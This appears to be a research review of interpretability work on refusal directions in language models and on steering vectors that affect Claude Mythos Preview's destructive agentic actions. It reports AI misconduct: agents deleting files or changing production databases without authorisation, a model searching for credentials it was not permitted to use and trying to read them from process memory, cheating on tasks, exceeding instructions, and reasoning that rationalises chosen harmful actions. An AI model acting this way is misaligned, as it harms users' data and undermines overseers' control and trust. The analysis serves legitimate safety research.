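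At the last token of the prompt, they subtracted each control's activation from its refusal prompt's activation and averaged the differences over the 213 sets. This gave a knowledge direction $\mathbf{k}$ and a safety direction $\mathbf{s}$ at every layer. The cosine between them rose through the early layers, peaked between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and stayed fairly high after that. At the peak it was 0.79 in Llama and Qwen and 0.71 in Gemma. The fine-tuned copies had slightly lower values, from 0.70 to 0.75. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, had values of 0.78 and 0.72, and a second set of 125 matched examples gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5.

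The overlap might come from wording that the prompts share. Son and colleagues reason that if it did, the two controls in a set should be at least as similar to each other as the two refusal prompts are. They find that the controls are more similar at every layer and take this as ruling out shared wording, although it is the result that shared wording predicts. The subtraction is a better defence because it cancels any wording that a refusal prompt shares with its control.

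Subtraction cannot cancel a difference that runs the same way in both pairs. In the phone-number example, both refusal prompts ask about an individual and both controls ask about an institution. The instructions for generating controls encouraged this by recommending public institutions for both kinds of control, along with official processes for the knowledge controls and official contact points for the safety controls. Some of the overlap may therefore encode whether a prompt asks about a private person or a public office.

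The choice of topics could also inflate the cosine. All 213 sets come from 20 sensitive categories, such as forged documents, account takeover and self-harm. A question about a fictional target in one of these categories may still look somewhat dangerous. The behavioural filter checked that each model refused, but not the reason it gave.

### How large is a projection of 0.92?

To measure how much the two directions have in common, Son and colleagues scaled both to length one and took their bisector, the direction halfway between them. Each had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, on the bisector, which they describe as the dominant part of the refusal shift. These values make the two directions appear nearly identical.

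The projection depends only on the cosine. If $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ are unit vectors with cosine $c$, their sum has length $\sqrt{2+2c}$, so

$$\hat{\mathbf{k}}\cdot\frac{\hat{\mathbf{k}}+\hat{\mathbf{s}}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{k}}+\hat{\mathbf{s}}\rVert}=\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

The part of each vector perpendicular to the bisector has length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.75 gives each vector a projection of 0.94 onto the bisector. Unrelated vectors, with a cosine of 0, still have projections of 0.71, because each lies 45 degrees from the bisector.

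| Cosine | Where it comes from | Projection on the bisector | Perpendicular part | Share of one vector's squared length along the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated vectors | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 0.049 | Aaliyan, mean over layers | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| 0.190 | *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | 0.77 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 0.699 | Son and colleagues, lowest model | 0.92 | 0.39 | 49% |
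| 0.794 | Son and colleagues, highest model | 0.95 | 0.32 | 63% |

The reported range is therefore the original cosine rescaled, with an effective minimum of 0.71. The last column is easier to interpret, and shows that between half and five eighths of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. That is a large overlap, but much of each direction is still specific to one kind of refusal.

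Son and colleagues also trained a probe to separate all the refusal prompts from all the controls. It beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 AUROC. This is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems, because a linear probe can separate the pooled prompts by combining two unrelated directions, one for each kind of refusal. A probe trained to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its own shuffled baseline by only about 0.11. This is better evidence of similarity, because it means the activations for the two kinds were hard to distinguish.

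### Transfer between probes

Son and colleagues then trained probes to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and tested them on the other kind. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Guessing would give 50%.

The safety probes did about as well on knowledge refusals as on held-out safety refusals, where their accuracy was 82% to 86%. The knowledge probes were 95% to 96% accurate on knowledge refusals. The gap between safety-to-knowledge and knowledge-to-safety transfer was 22 to 27 points in every model, and it also appeared in the newer models and when the researchers reversed the order of fine-tuning.

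They interpret the asymmetry to mean that safety refusal depends mostly on a component shared by both kinds of refusal, while knowledge refusal depends more on a component of its own. The angle between the two directions cannot explain the asymmetry, because the cosine is the same whichever direction is taken first. A less interesting possibility is that an invented name is such an easy clue that a knowledge probe learns little else, and that clue is useless for safety prompts. A safety probe has no such shortcut, so it may learn something broader, which could be either the decision to refuse or the difference between a person and an institution.

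Transfer can also be high between directions that are almost perpendicular. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used a safety-refusal direction to sort mathematics questions into answerable and impossible ones. The mean AUROC across 11 models was 0.83, even though the mean cosine between the safety-refusal direction and the impossibility direction was 0.087. Du and Hu attribute the high AUROC to surface differences between the prompts, such as format and syntax.

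### The commit-then-specify account

Son and colleagues summarise their findings as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. On this account, an early component common to both kinds of refusal produces the commitment, and later layers add either uncertainty or a rule against the request. This would explain why the two refusals sound alike but give different reasons.

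As evidence for the second stage, Son and colleagues measured how far the knowledge and safety shifts at each layer pointed along a fixed axis, the perpendicular part of the final layer's knowledge direction. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network. In the last layers, the knowledge value became positive and the safety value became negative.

Part of that result follows from the geometry. The two perpendicular parts at any layer are exact opposites, because $\hat{\mathbf{k}}+\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ lies along the bisector and has no perpendicular part. Since the axis was taken from the final layer, the two shifts had to have opposite signs there. Only the flat stretch before that layer is informative, and it is ambiguous because activations usually grow from layer to layer and the researchers did not scale the shifts to equal length. Small early projections may therefore partly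 reflect small early vectors. Taking the axis from other layers gave a similar late divergence but does not solve this problem.

The directions' effects on vocabulary are more persuasive evidence. Son and colleagues converted the final-layer common direction into scores for output words, and it favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions had "presently" and "based" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) is also consistent with late layers shaping the wording. In one component of Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction, the main features at layer 9 concerned procedural subjects such as chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concerned apologies and safety warnings. Ablating the component at layer 31 reduced outright refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%, and another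 15% of prompts received deflections that changed the subject or the framing.

It is less certain when the commitment occurs. The two directions are most alike in the first half of the network, but in the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the attention heads that contributed most to the common direction were in the last fifth. Information about the grounds for declining also appears before the final layers. At the layer of greatest overlap, the perpendicular parts already had lengths of 0.32 to 0.39, and the gap in probe transfer was present from early layers. These results fit a shared component alongside specific ones as well as they fit two successive stages.

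The steering experiments tested only whether adding a direction is enough to cause a refusal. Adding either direction raised refusals of the control prompts, strongly in the fine-tuned Llama, moderately in Qwen and weakly in Gemma. The researchers did not subtract or ablate the directions, so they could not test whether a knowledge refusal needs the part it shares with safety. They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", so a direction that mainly promotes those words would also appear to raise refusals.

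### Removing one direction and watching the other behaviour

Aaliyan ran the missing test, comparing the difference-in-means directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between them averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The strongest ablation of the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while knowledge refusals went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If both behaviours depended on the same direction, knowledge refusals should have fallen sharply too.

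The reverse test was inconclusive because ablating the knowledge direction had little effect even on knowledge refusals, although a probe at the selected layer identified the questions that called for them with 100% accuracy. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which may explain the weak effect. If Llama declines by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, its knowledge direction may mostly track the signal for a known answer. That signal is already absent when the name is unfamiliar, so setting the component to zero would change nothing. Subtracting a fixed amount could instead push the activation into the range that normally goes with a known answer.

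*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* successfully used subtraction to find its directions. The main experiments were on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. For the knowledge direction, the experimenters replaced the real name in each ordinary trivia question with a fictional one. For the harm direction, they replaced the action and its object in each harmful instruction with harmless ones. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. They also built a direction for ambiguous questions.

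The cosine between the knowledge direction and the harm direction that steered most effectively was 0.19. Yet subtracting either one reduced the other kind of abstention in some middle layers. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the unmodified model wrote that it did not recall such a character and expressed uncertainty. After the experimenters subtracted the harm direction, it wrote that she was one of the main characters and named an actress, Emily Lacey, who does not exist. It also wrote "Let me verify" but only repeated the name.

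The small cosine is compatible with the visible effect. The experimenters scaled each direction to length one and subtracted 16 times the resulting vector. With a cosine of 0.19, subtracting the harm direction also removes about $16 \times 0.19 \approx 3$ units along the knowledge direction. They tested strengths as low as 2 and 4 and report noticeable effects even from weak steering. The calculation is rough because the 0.19 compares a knowledge direction at layer 19 with a harm direction at layer 17, but a small overlap can matter if the steering is strong enough. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect in a single control run, so disturbing the model is unlikely to explain the effect by itself.

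Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions made the model less likely to decline questions about fictional names. For example, it said that a novelist had written the national anthem of Pineworth, a country it had previously recognised as unreal. The subtraction did not affect its refusals of harmful requests. If a single variable controlled caution in general, the subtraction should have reduced all three kinds of abstention. The directions seem instead to overlap partially, with ambiguity closer to ignorance than to harm.

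Ablation and subtraction therefore test different things. Aaliyan's ablation result suggests that Llama can decline for lack of knowledge without the safety direction. In Qwen3-4B, strongly subtracting the harm direction can prevent such a refusal, but this could happen even if the refusal does not normally depend on that direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared more kinds of refusal, but none of their 11 categories consists only of refusals due to missing knowledge. The closest are four categories from the CoCoNot benchmark: requests that are incomplete, that have no determinate answer, that exceed the model's abilities, and that treat the model as human. Their results in Gemma 2 9B show how much a cosine can depend on the source of the prompts.

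| Request type | Cosine with a safety direction from WildGuardMix | Cosine with a safety direction from CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Treats the model as human | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The two columns use the same layer, token position and harmless prompts, and differ only in the harmful prompts used. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the difference between the columns.

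A likely explanation is the style of the datasets. All the harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix, so that dataset's style cancels out in the first safety direction. Each CoCoNot direction subtracts WildGuardMix prompts from CoCoNot prompts, so it keeps whatever distinguishes the two datasets. The CoCoNot safety direction shares these differences with the other four CoCoNot directions. The CoCoNot safety prompts may also be closer in substance to the other types. Either way, changing the safety prompts moved the cosine across most of the gap between Aaliyan's result and that of Son and colleagues.

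Joad and colleagues describe the 11 directions as one control knob, because strong steering along nearly all of them made the models refuse most prompts, both harmful and harmless. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in two of the three models. With it, Llama refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, and Qwen stayed near its unsteered rate of 50%. Gemma refused at least 93% of harmless prompts with every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. The knob is a fair description of strong steering, but it fits moderate steering less well. At a lower strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 47% to 71% of harmless prompts, compared with at least 96% for the others.

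The reasons given for refusing also varied. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma responded to a question about how to steal money from an old lady by saying it could not understand the question. In a sample of 25 harmful prompts, steering along the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities made every refusal cite the model's limitations. Steering can therefore make a model cite ability or comprehension when refusing a request it would normally refuse on safety grounds, much as the commit-then-specify account predicts. The effect was less reliable in Llama and Qwen, where steering along some of the non-safety directions mostly produced ordinary safety refusals.

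Joad and colleagues also ablated a direction computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, and counted how many existing refusals disappeared.

| Model | Safety and content-policy refusals removed | Refusals of the four non-safety types removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 53% |

Most non-safety refusals remained in Gemma, which resembles Aaliyan's result for knowledge, but most disappeared in Qwen. The effect also depends heavily on which prompts are used to compute the direction. A second direction, computed from a different sample of 32 harmful WildGuardMix prompts, removed only 2% of all Gemma's refusals, compared with 76% for the first. If ablating one such direction leaves another behaviour in place, that is therefore weak evidence that the two behaviours are separate, unless the ablation also removes the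 behaviour it targets. Aaliyan's safety ablation did remove its target behaviour.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rank Gemma's 16,384 features at each of three layers by how strongly they were associated with refusal. About 880 of the top 1,000 were the same in all 11 categories. That is a long list compared with the ten features they used for steering, and it may include many that are only weakly associated with refusal. Some features also received different labels in different datasets. For example, the same feature appeared to represent missing input in one set of prompts and requests for malware in another. A single feature may respond to both kinds of problem, or the automatic labelling may reflect the subject matter of the prompts in each dataset.

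### Questions that have no answer

Du and Hu studied a different kind of self-checking: recognizing questions that have no valid answer because they break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes give it as 0. Before the models had written anything, a single direction separated impossible mathematics and programming prompts from answerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

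Du and Hu found a mean cosine of 0.087 between the impossibility direction and the safety-refusal direction, with values from 0.02 to 0.13. They had first removed from the impossibility direction the 100 directions along which the activations of answerable prompts varied most. Without that step, the mean cosine was 0.24, and it reached 0.78 in one case. The removed part, which they associate with topic, format and syntax, accounted for about 81% of the overlap measured without that step. Here too, a reasonable choice of method can turn a moderate overlap into a very small one.

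A model can recognise that a question is impossible and still answer it, so they also computed a direction from behaviour by comparing impossible prompts where the model pointed out the problem with those it answered anyway. This direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction and only 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. The models almost never used standard refusal language on these prompts, and described the problem when they noticed one.

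In Mistral 7B, adding the recognition direction made the model object to answerable questions 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it removed correct objections, by a margin of 38 to 44 points. The effects were less consistent in three other models. A language model helped label the responses. Explicit refusals such as "I cannot" hardly changed, rising by more than 5 points in only one of the 48 conditions where Du and Hu could measure them.

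The two directions were also separate before refusal training. In six comparisons between a base model and its chat version, the cosine between the direction for impossible questions and the one for refusal differed by only 0.04 on average, even though chat training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. These results concern broken rules, and Du and Hu caution against extending them to missing knowledge. When the answer was simply absent from a passage, adding the direction changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 points.

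### Why the angles differ

The choice of layer explains little of the disagreement between Son and colleagues and Aaliyan. Son and colleagues report the cosine from the layer where it is highest, which favours a large number, but Aaliyan's highest value in any layer of Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.183. The choice could matter more for the 0.19 in Qwen3-4B, which compares directions from two different layers. Fine-tuning the models for both kinds of refusal doesn't explain the disagreement either, because it slightly lowered the cosine in all three families that Son and colleagues tuned this way.

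Filtering prompts by how the model responds probably raises the cosine between the two directions. If every model refuses every refusal prompt and answers every control, both directions contain the difference between being about to decline and being about to answer. The Qwen3-4B study did not filter its prompts this way, so its knowledge direction was computed partly from questions about fictional names that the model would have answered anyway. That would dilute any signal for declining. But filtering does not guarantee a high cosine. Joad and colleagues also used prompts that the model had refused, and their WildGuardMix safety direction had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the non-safety types.

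This leaves the prompts as the most likely main cause. Matching prompts removes accidental differences between datasets that would make the two directions look less alike, which is a good reason to prefer it. The Qwen3-4B study found that directions from matched pairs steered more strongly than directions from separately collected prompts. However, it matched prompts only within each kind of abstention, so its knowledge pairs were trivia questions and its harm pairs were instructions. Son and colleagues matched all four prompts in a set, but this may have given both pairs the same accidental difference between individuals and institutions, which would make the directions look more alike. The true overlap for prompts that differ only in the reason to refuse may therefore be above Aaliyan's 0.05 but below 0.7. One could test this by keeping the sets of four and using private individuals in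 some controls and institutions in others.

### A shared way of declining

The overlap that remains after these objections seems to reflect a shared step of declining more than a shared tendency to be careful. It was largest when experimenters kept only prompts that every model refused. The component shared by both kinds of refusal makes words of apology more likely. Joad and colleagues could trigger refusals using many different directions, often with a stated reason that did not fit the request. When models detect a problem but do not refuse, as with impossible mathematics, the overlap with safety refusal nearly disappears.

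The Susie Trenton example is the best evidence for a shared disposition. Subtracting the harm direction changed the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and a model that had doubted the character's existence began to assert it. A disposition that controls both harm-avoidance and doubt would have this effect, but so would a push towards answering, because a model that has to give a name also has to treat the character as real. Measuring the model's confidence that the character exists separately from its willingness to answer could distinguish the two explanations, but the study measured only whether the model abstained.

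Declining to answer is only one form of self-checking, so even if refusing harm and admitting ignorance used exactly the same direction, we would learn little about the other forms. Du and Hu made Mistral point out more problems while barely increasing refusals. None of these studies measured whether changing a safety direction changes how often a model rechecks its work, although Qwen3-4B would have been a convenient model to test because it writes out its reasoning.

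## Stopping to think before a risky action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a sales report shows the wrong total, and the agent traces the problem to a faulty record in the company's live database. If the agent corrects the record, it may be misreading the request, since the user asked only for a diagnosis, and it may destroy data that nobody can restore. Self-checking and harm-avoidance both call for the agent to stop and think before running the command. If one disposition drives both, it should be easier to see in such cases than in refusals, where the two kinds of caution may share only a way of declining.

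The most direct evidence comes from the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the abilities and safety of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered this model to a limited number of partners in April 2026 and has since released stronger models. The card analyzes why earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions.

### Replaying destructive actions

Anthropic collected transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. In each one, the model took an action that was irreversible or hard to reverse, and that the user had not adequately authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's work, deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete, and changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model write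 new continuations.

In some continuations, the model deliberated in a thinking block before its next action. This generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it made their risks more salient. The researchers then steered the model with many vectors they expected to matter, including persona vectors, sparse autoencoder features, and emotion vectors computed from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Three groups of vectors reliably changed how often the model acted destructively.

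| Vectors added | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigor | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The card charts the sizes of these effects, with 95% confidence intervals across scenarios. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, estimates from the chart about 4% more destructive actions for positive emotions and 5% to 6% fewer for negative emotions and rigor. These rough estimates have no intervals and are presumably in percentage points, since the chart plots differences between rates. Each difference compares adding a vector with subtracting it, so the change from the unsteered model is probably smaller, perhaps half as large. The vectors therefore make destructive actions only slightly more or less likely, whereas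 ablating a refusal direction can remove most of a model's refusals.

Steering probably didn't cause these results through general disruption, because that would not make positive and negative emotions have opposite effects. Taking the difference between adding and subtracting a vector also cancels any effect shared by both. But the researchers tested many vectors and described the groups that worked, and they don't mention comparing them with random vectors in this experiment, as they did elsewhere in the card.

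They also looked for the same pattern without steering by comparing the actions leading up to a destructive command with those leading up to a benign thinking block in otherwise similar transcripts. Before destructive commands, the positive-emotion vectors were more active on average, and the negative-emotion and rigor vectors were less active. According to *Section 4b*, the gap for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the last five actions, while the other two groups fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations below the comparison transcripts.

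This makes it less likely that the steering results are an artefact of unnaturally strong activations. However, the model stopped to think in all the benign transcripts, so the vectors may predict whether the model will deliberate rather than whether it will do damage. One could check this by adding a third group of transcripts, in which the model carried on harmlessly without a thinking block.

### More rigor, but also more overeagerness

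Anthropic gave the same partial transcripts to the pretrained model and to the final one, which had been further trained as an assistant. Activity along the emotion vectors was mostly similar in the two models, but activity along the rigor vectors was higher in the final one. Anthropic considers this consistent with the further training having instilled a disposition to deliberate before acting.

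Behaviour changed less uniformly. In a separate test, the researchers took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them before the misbehaviour, and had the trained and pretrained models continue them. The trained model took destructive actions and concealed things somewhat less often than the pretrained one, but it cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often. The share of continuations showing each behaviour changed by −0.13 for destructive actions, +0.25 for exceeding instructions and +0.35 for cheating (*Section 4b*).

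If a stronger disposition to be careful governed all of these behaviours, overeagerness should have decreased too. The design may exaggerate the increases, because every transcript came from a case where the trained model had misbehaved. But that selection should also have made a decrease in destructive actions harder to find. Anthropic had trouble linking the changes to internal representations, partly because the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training. It had more success searching the training data, where it found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour. Training may therefore have changed several specific habits rather than one general level of caution.

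### A feature that can encourage or prevent an action

One sparse autoencoder feature shows that danger-related activity can be a misleading measure of caution. In one transcript, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials in places it had no permission to use, and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process.

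A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals during this search and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory. The network therefore represented the action as risky, but the model continued. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the assessment of risk. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

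Subtracting the risky-code feature made the model work on the task by ordinary means, without considering the search for credentials. Adding the feature also reduced the search, but because the model called the task unsafe and declined to go on. In *Section 4b*, strong amplification reduced the rate of continued searching from about 0.9 to nearly zero and raised the refusal rate to 1.0. In some other situations, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more frequent, and only stronger amplification made the model refuse.

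Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the idea of the transgressive action and a negative judgement of it. In this account, a small push makes the action more salient, while a large one activates enough of the negative judgement to trigger refusal. As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and high in arousal. The closest are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine of 0.13. That similarity is small, and the emotions probably have similar vectors to one another, so the ten matches are not independent pieces of evidence.

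The feature affects harm-avoidance, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that amplifying it made the model doubt its understanding of the task. The chart for the main experiment compares positive with negative steering, which can hide effects like this one. Adding and subtracting this feature both reduced the search for credentials, so the difference between them could be close to zero even though each had a large effect.

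### Does caution work through deliberation?

The main experiment's results fit a cautiousness disposition, because the same vectors made the model think more and do less damage. They also fit a simpler explanation, in which a vector makes a thinking block more likely, and the model notices the risks while thinking and then holds back. If so, anything that made the model think more would reduce destructive actions, even if it had nothing to do with caution.

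The result for frustration favours the simpler chain because frustration, unlike paranoia, has no obvious connection with caution and might have been expected to make the model more reckless. Anthropic calls the emotion results somewhat unexpected and compares them to rumination and a reduced sense of agency in people with negative feelings. It interprets the results as showing that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative emotions and rigor push it to stop and think. This interpretation is close to the simpler chain, although the negative-emotion vectors could also overlap with some representation of danger.

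A little algebra shows what one would have to measure. Let $q$ be the share of continuations with a thinking block, $d_T$ the rate of destructive actions in those continuations, and $d_N$ the rate in the others. The overall rate is $D = q\,d_T + (1-q)\,d_N$. The difference in $D$ between adding and subtracting a vector splits into two parts:

$$\Delta D = \underbrace{\Delta q\,(\bar d_T - \bar d_N)}_{\text{change in how often the model thinks}} + \underbrace{\bar q\,\Delta d_T + (1-\bar q)\,\Delta d_N}_{\text{change in behaviour with or without thinking}}$$

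Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two steering conditions and a bar is their average. In the simplest version of the chain, the second part is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking lowers the rate of destructive actions from 50% to 20%, and that steering raises the share of continuations with thinking from 40% to 58%. The first part is then $0.18 \times (-0.30)$, or −5.4 percentage points. That is about as large as the effect read off the rigor chart in *Section 4b*, so a moderate increase in thinking could explain the whole effect.

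The card shows how steering changed how often the model thought and how often it took destructive actions, but it does not break down the destructive actions by whether the model had thought first. Even that breakdown would not be conclusive, because steering also affects which situations prompt a thinking block and what the block contains. If the continuations were short, a model that spent its turn thinking would also have less opportunity to run a destructive command.

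A better test would hold deliberation fixed. Experimenters could insert the same thinking block into every continuation and steer only the tokens after it. The "cautious" vector should have no effect if it works only by prompting thought, but should still reduce destructive actions if it acts on a broader disposition. Experimenters could also generate a thinking block under steering and give its text to an unsteered model. If the text reproduced the whole effect, that would support the simpler explanation that steering works by prompting thought. A third condition could force the model to open a thinking block without steering, to see whether thinking alone is enough to reduce destructive actions.

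Nobody appears to have published such a test for destructive actions. It would also leave part of the question open, because a vector that reduced damage with deliberation held fixed would affect harm-avoidance directly but might not affect self-checking. Testing that would require tasks where the model can make mistakes but cannot do harm, such as editing a copy of a file that the user can easily restore. One could also record whether the model uses its thinking blocks to check its understanding of the request, the possible damage, or both.

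### Steering refusals during reasoning

The closest existing evidence on whether steering works through deliberation comes from refusals. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They sorted its replies to harmful requests into refusals and compliant answers, then computed a difference-in-means direction from the first 150 tokens of reasoning. They called this a "caution" direction because the reasoning was visibly cautious where activations aligned with it.

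The direction's name is broader than the method supports. The researchers sorted the examples by whether the model finally refused, and the cautious passages were about legal and ethical consequences, not about whether the model had made a mistake. A later version of the paper, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, refers to refusal directions instead. The direction is therefore evidence about harm-avoidance during reasoning, but it does not show whether self-checking uses it too.

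A probe on the reasoning tokens predicted refusal better than one on the last tokens of the prompt. Earlier work had located the decision at those last tokens in models that do not reason first. Yamaguchi and colleagues then ablated the direction, either throughout or only while the model was reasoning. They scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. They also added the direction on prompts the model had previously answered.

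| Intervention | Score before | Score after, all tokens | Score after, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Adding the direction | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Most of the effect on the answer remained when the researchers altered the model's activations only during its reasoning, as the simpler chain would predict. But the written reasoning may not carry all of that effect. While writing its answer, the model can still attend to the altered activations at the reasoning tokens, which may hold information that the text does not.

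The later version extends the work to four models. It reports that holding a particular passage of reasoning fixed greatly reduced the variation in whether a model refused, so the reasoning influences the outcome. In the Llama model, the first sentence sometimes largely determined whether the model refused, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refusal developed more gradually. Ablating the direction also damaged general abilities somewhat, so its effects are less specific than the first results suggested.

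One example from GPT-OSS-20B shows that thinking about risk is not always protective. After Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the model's reasoning still included a caution about legality and a remark that the request's wording was suspicious. It also included the possibility that the user was a researcher, and the model gave a harmful answer. Safety therefore depends on what the reasoning contains and how much it influences the answer, as well as on the amount of reasoning. The claim that any additional thinking makes a model safer is probably wrong.

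*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steers refusal while holding the reasoning fixed, which comes closer to the experiment still missing for destructive actions. In the same Llama model, steering reversed refusal in 39% of cases when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering.

The 39% is evidence that steering can change refusal directly, without changing the written reasoning. The higher figures indicate that the original reasoning kept the model refusing, and that rewriting it under steering removed that effect. Both routes seem to matter for refusals in this model. It is reasonable to expect a similar mixture for destructive actions, but this extrapolates from a small model and from a direction that targets refusal itself. The effect of a persona vector such as "perfectionist" might depend more on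 deliberation.

Changing only the text of a model's reasoning can also change its behaviour. *Thought Editing* describes inserting sentences into the reasoning while the model is still writing it, which shifted behaviour in five kinds of test, including blackmail, cheating on tasks and compliance with harmful requests. The result supports the link from written reasoning to action. The inserted sentences were meant to redirect the reasoning, though, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking longer would have had the same effect.

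There is some evidence against treating a model's written reasoning as the cause of its actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes transcripts in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action that it seemed to have already chosen. The evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. Anthropic applied it mostly to an early version of the model and to transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Such tools can invent details, and the card doesn't report how often this pattern occurred. If the descriptions are accurate, the model's deliberation in those cases served more to justify the action than to check it.

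### Later Claude models

Three later system cards do not report repeating the steering experiment on destructive actions. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, list steering experiments on whether the model represents a situation as a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, adds steering against representations of being graded. The September card's analysis of internal activations relies on natural language autoencoders.

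In the June experiment, steering the model against awareness of grading made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls. The experiment used coding environments where the model could gain by pleasing an automated grader. Anthropic found that the steering mainly affected how the model presented its work, not how it solved the task. Some of what looks like self-doubt in a transcript may therefore be a style that graders reward.

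The cards also compare successive models, and these comparisons give a mixed picture of whether the two kinds of caution change together.

| Comparison | Harm-avoidance | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 | Fewer reckless and destructive actions, fewer over-refusals | Less likely to leave flawed code unreported |
| Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 | More overeager or destructive actions | Less likely to check documentation before running a command |
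| Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 | Fewer dangerous actions in settings it takes for simulations | Less likely to abstain on factual questions |

The first two rows are consistent with a single disposition governing how carefully a model acts. Opus 4.8 improved on both kinds of caution, and Mythos 5 did worse on both. In the test behind the second row, a user quotes a teammate's subtly wrong example of a command. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 more often ran the command and corrected itself afterwards. That habit is harmless when the command can be undone but could do serious damage otherwise.

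Other results in the same cards do not fit a single disposition. Opus 4.8 took fewer destructive actions but also refused fewer harmless requests, so it was more cautious when acting and less ready to refuse. Mythos 5 was worse at checking a command before running it, but it had a perfect score for admitting that it did not know how to use an unfamiliar tool that it could not look up. This suggests that admitting ignorance and verifying before acting are separate abilities.

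The test of whether a model acts dangerously when it believes it is in a simulation combines self-checking and harm-avoidance more closely than the other tests, because a model that wrongly concludes its surroundings are not real can do real damage. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to act harmfully on this test, and less prone to motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches conclusions that suit the task. However, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on a benchmark of factual questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, so its better checking of a dangerous assumption did not come with a greater readiness to admit ignorance.

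As with any comparison between whole models, these differences may also reflect what the developer chose to train for.

### Would a verification direction change refusals?

In its steering experiment, Anthropic used personality and emotion vectors and measured their effect on harm. A similar experiment could test whether steering with a self-checking vector, such as a backtracking or uncertainty direction extracted from written reasoning, makes the model refuse more harmful requests or take fewer destructive actions. No published study appears to have done this. Venhoff et al. and Cheng et al. measured how steering changed the model's reasoning, expressed confidence or answer accuracy, but not its effect on safety.

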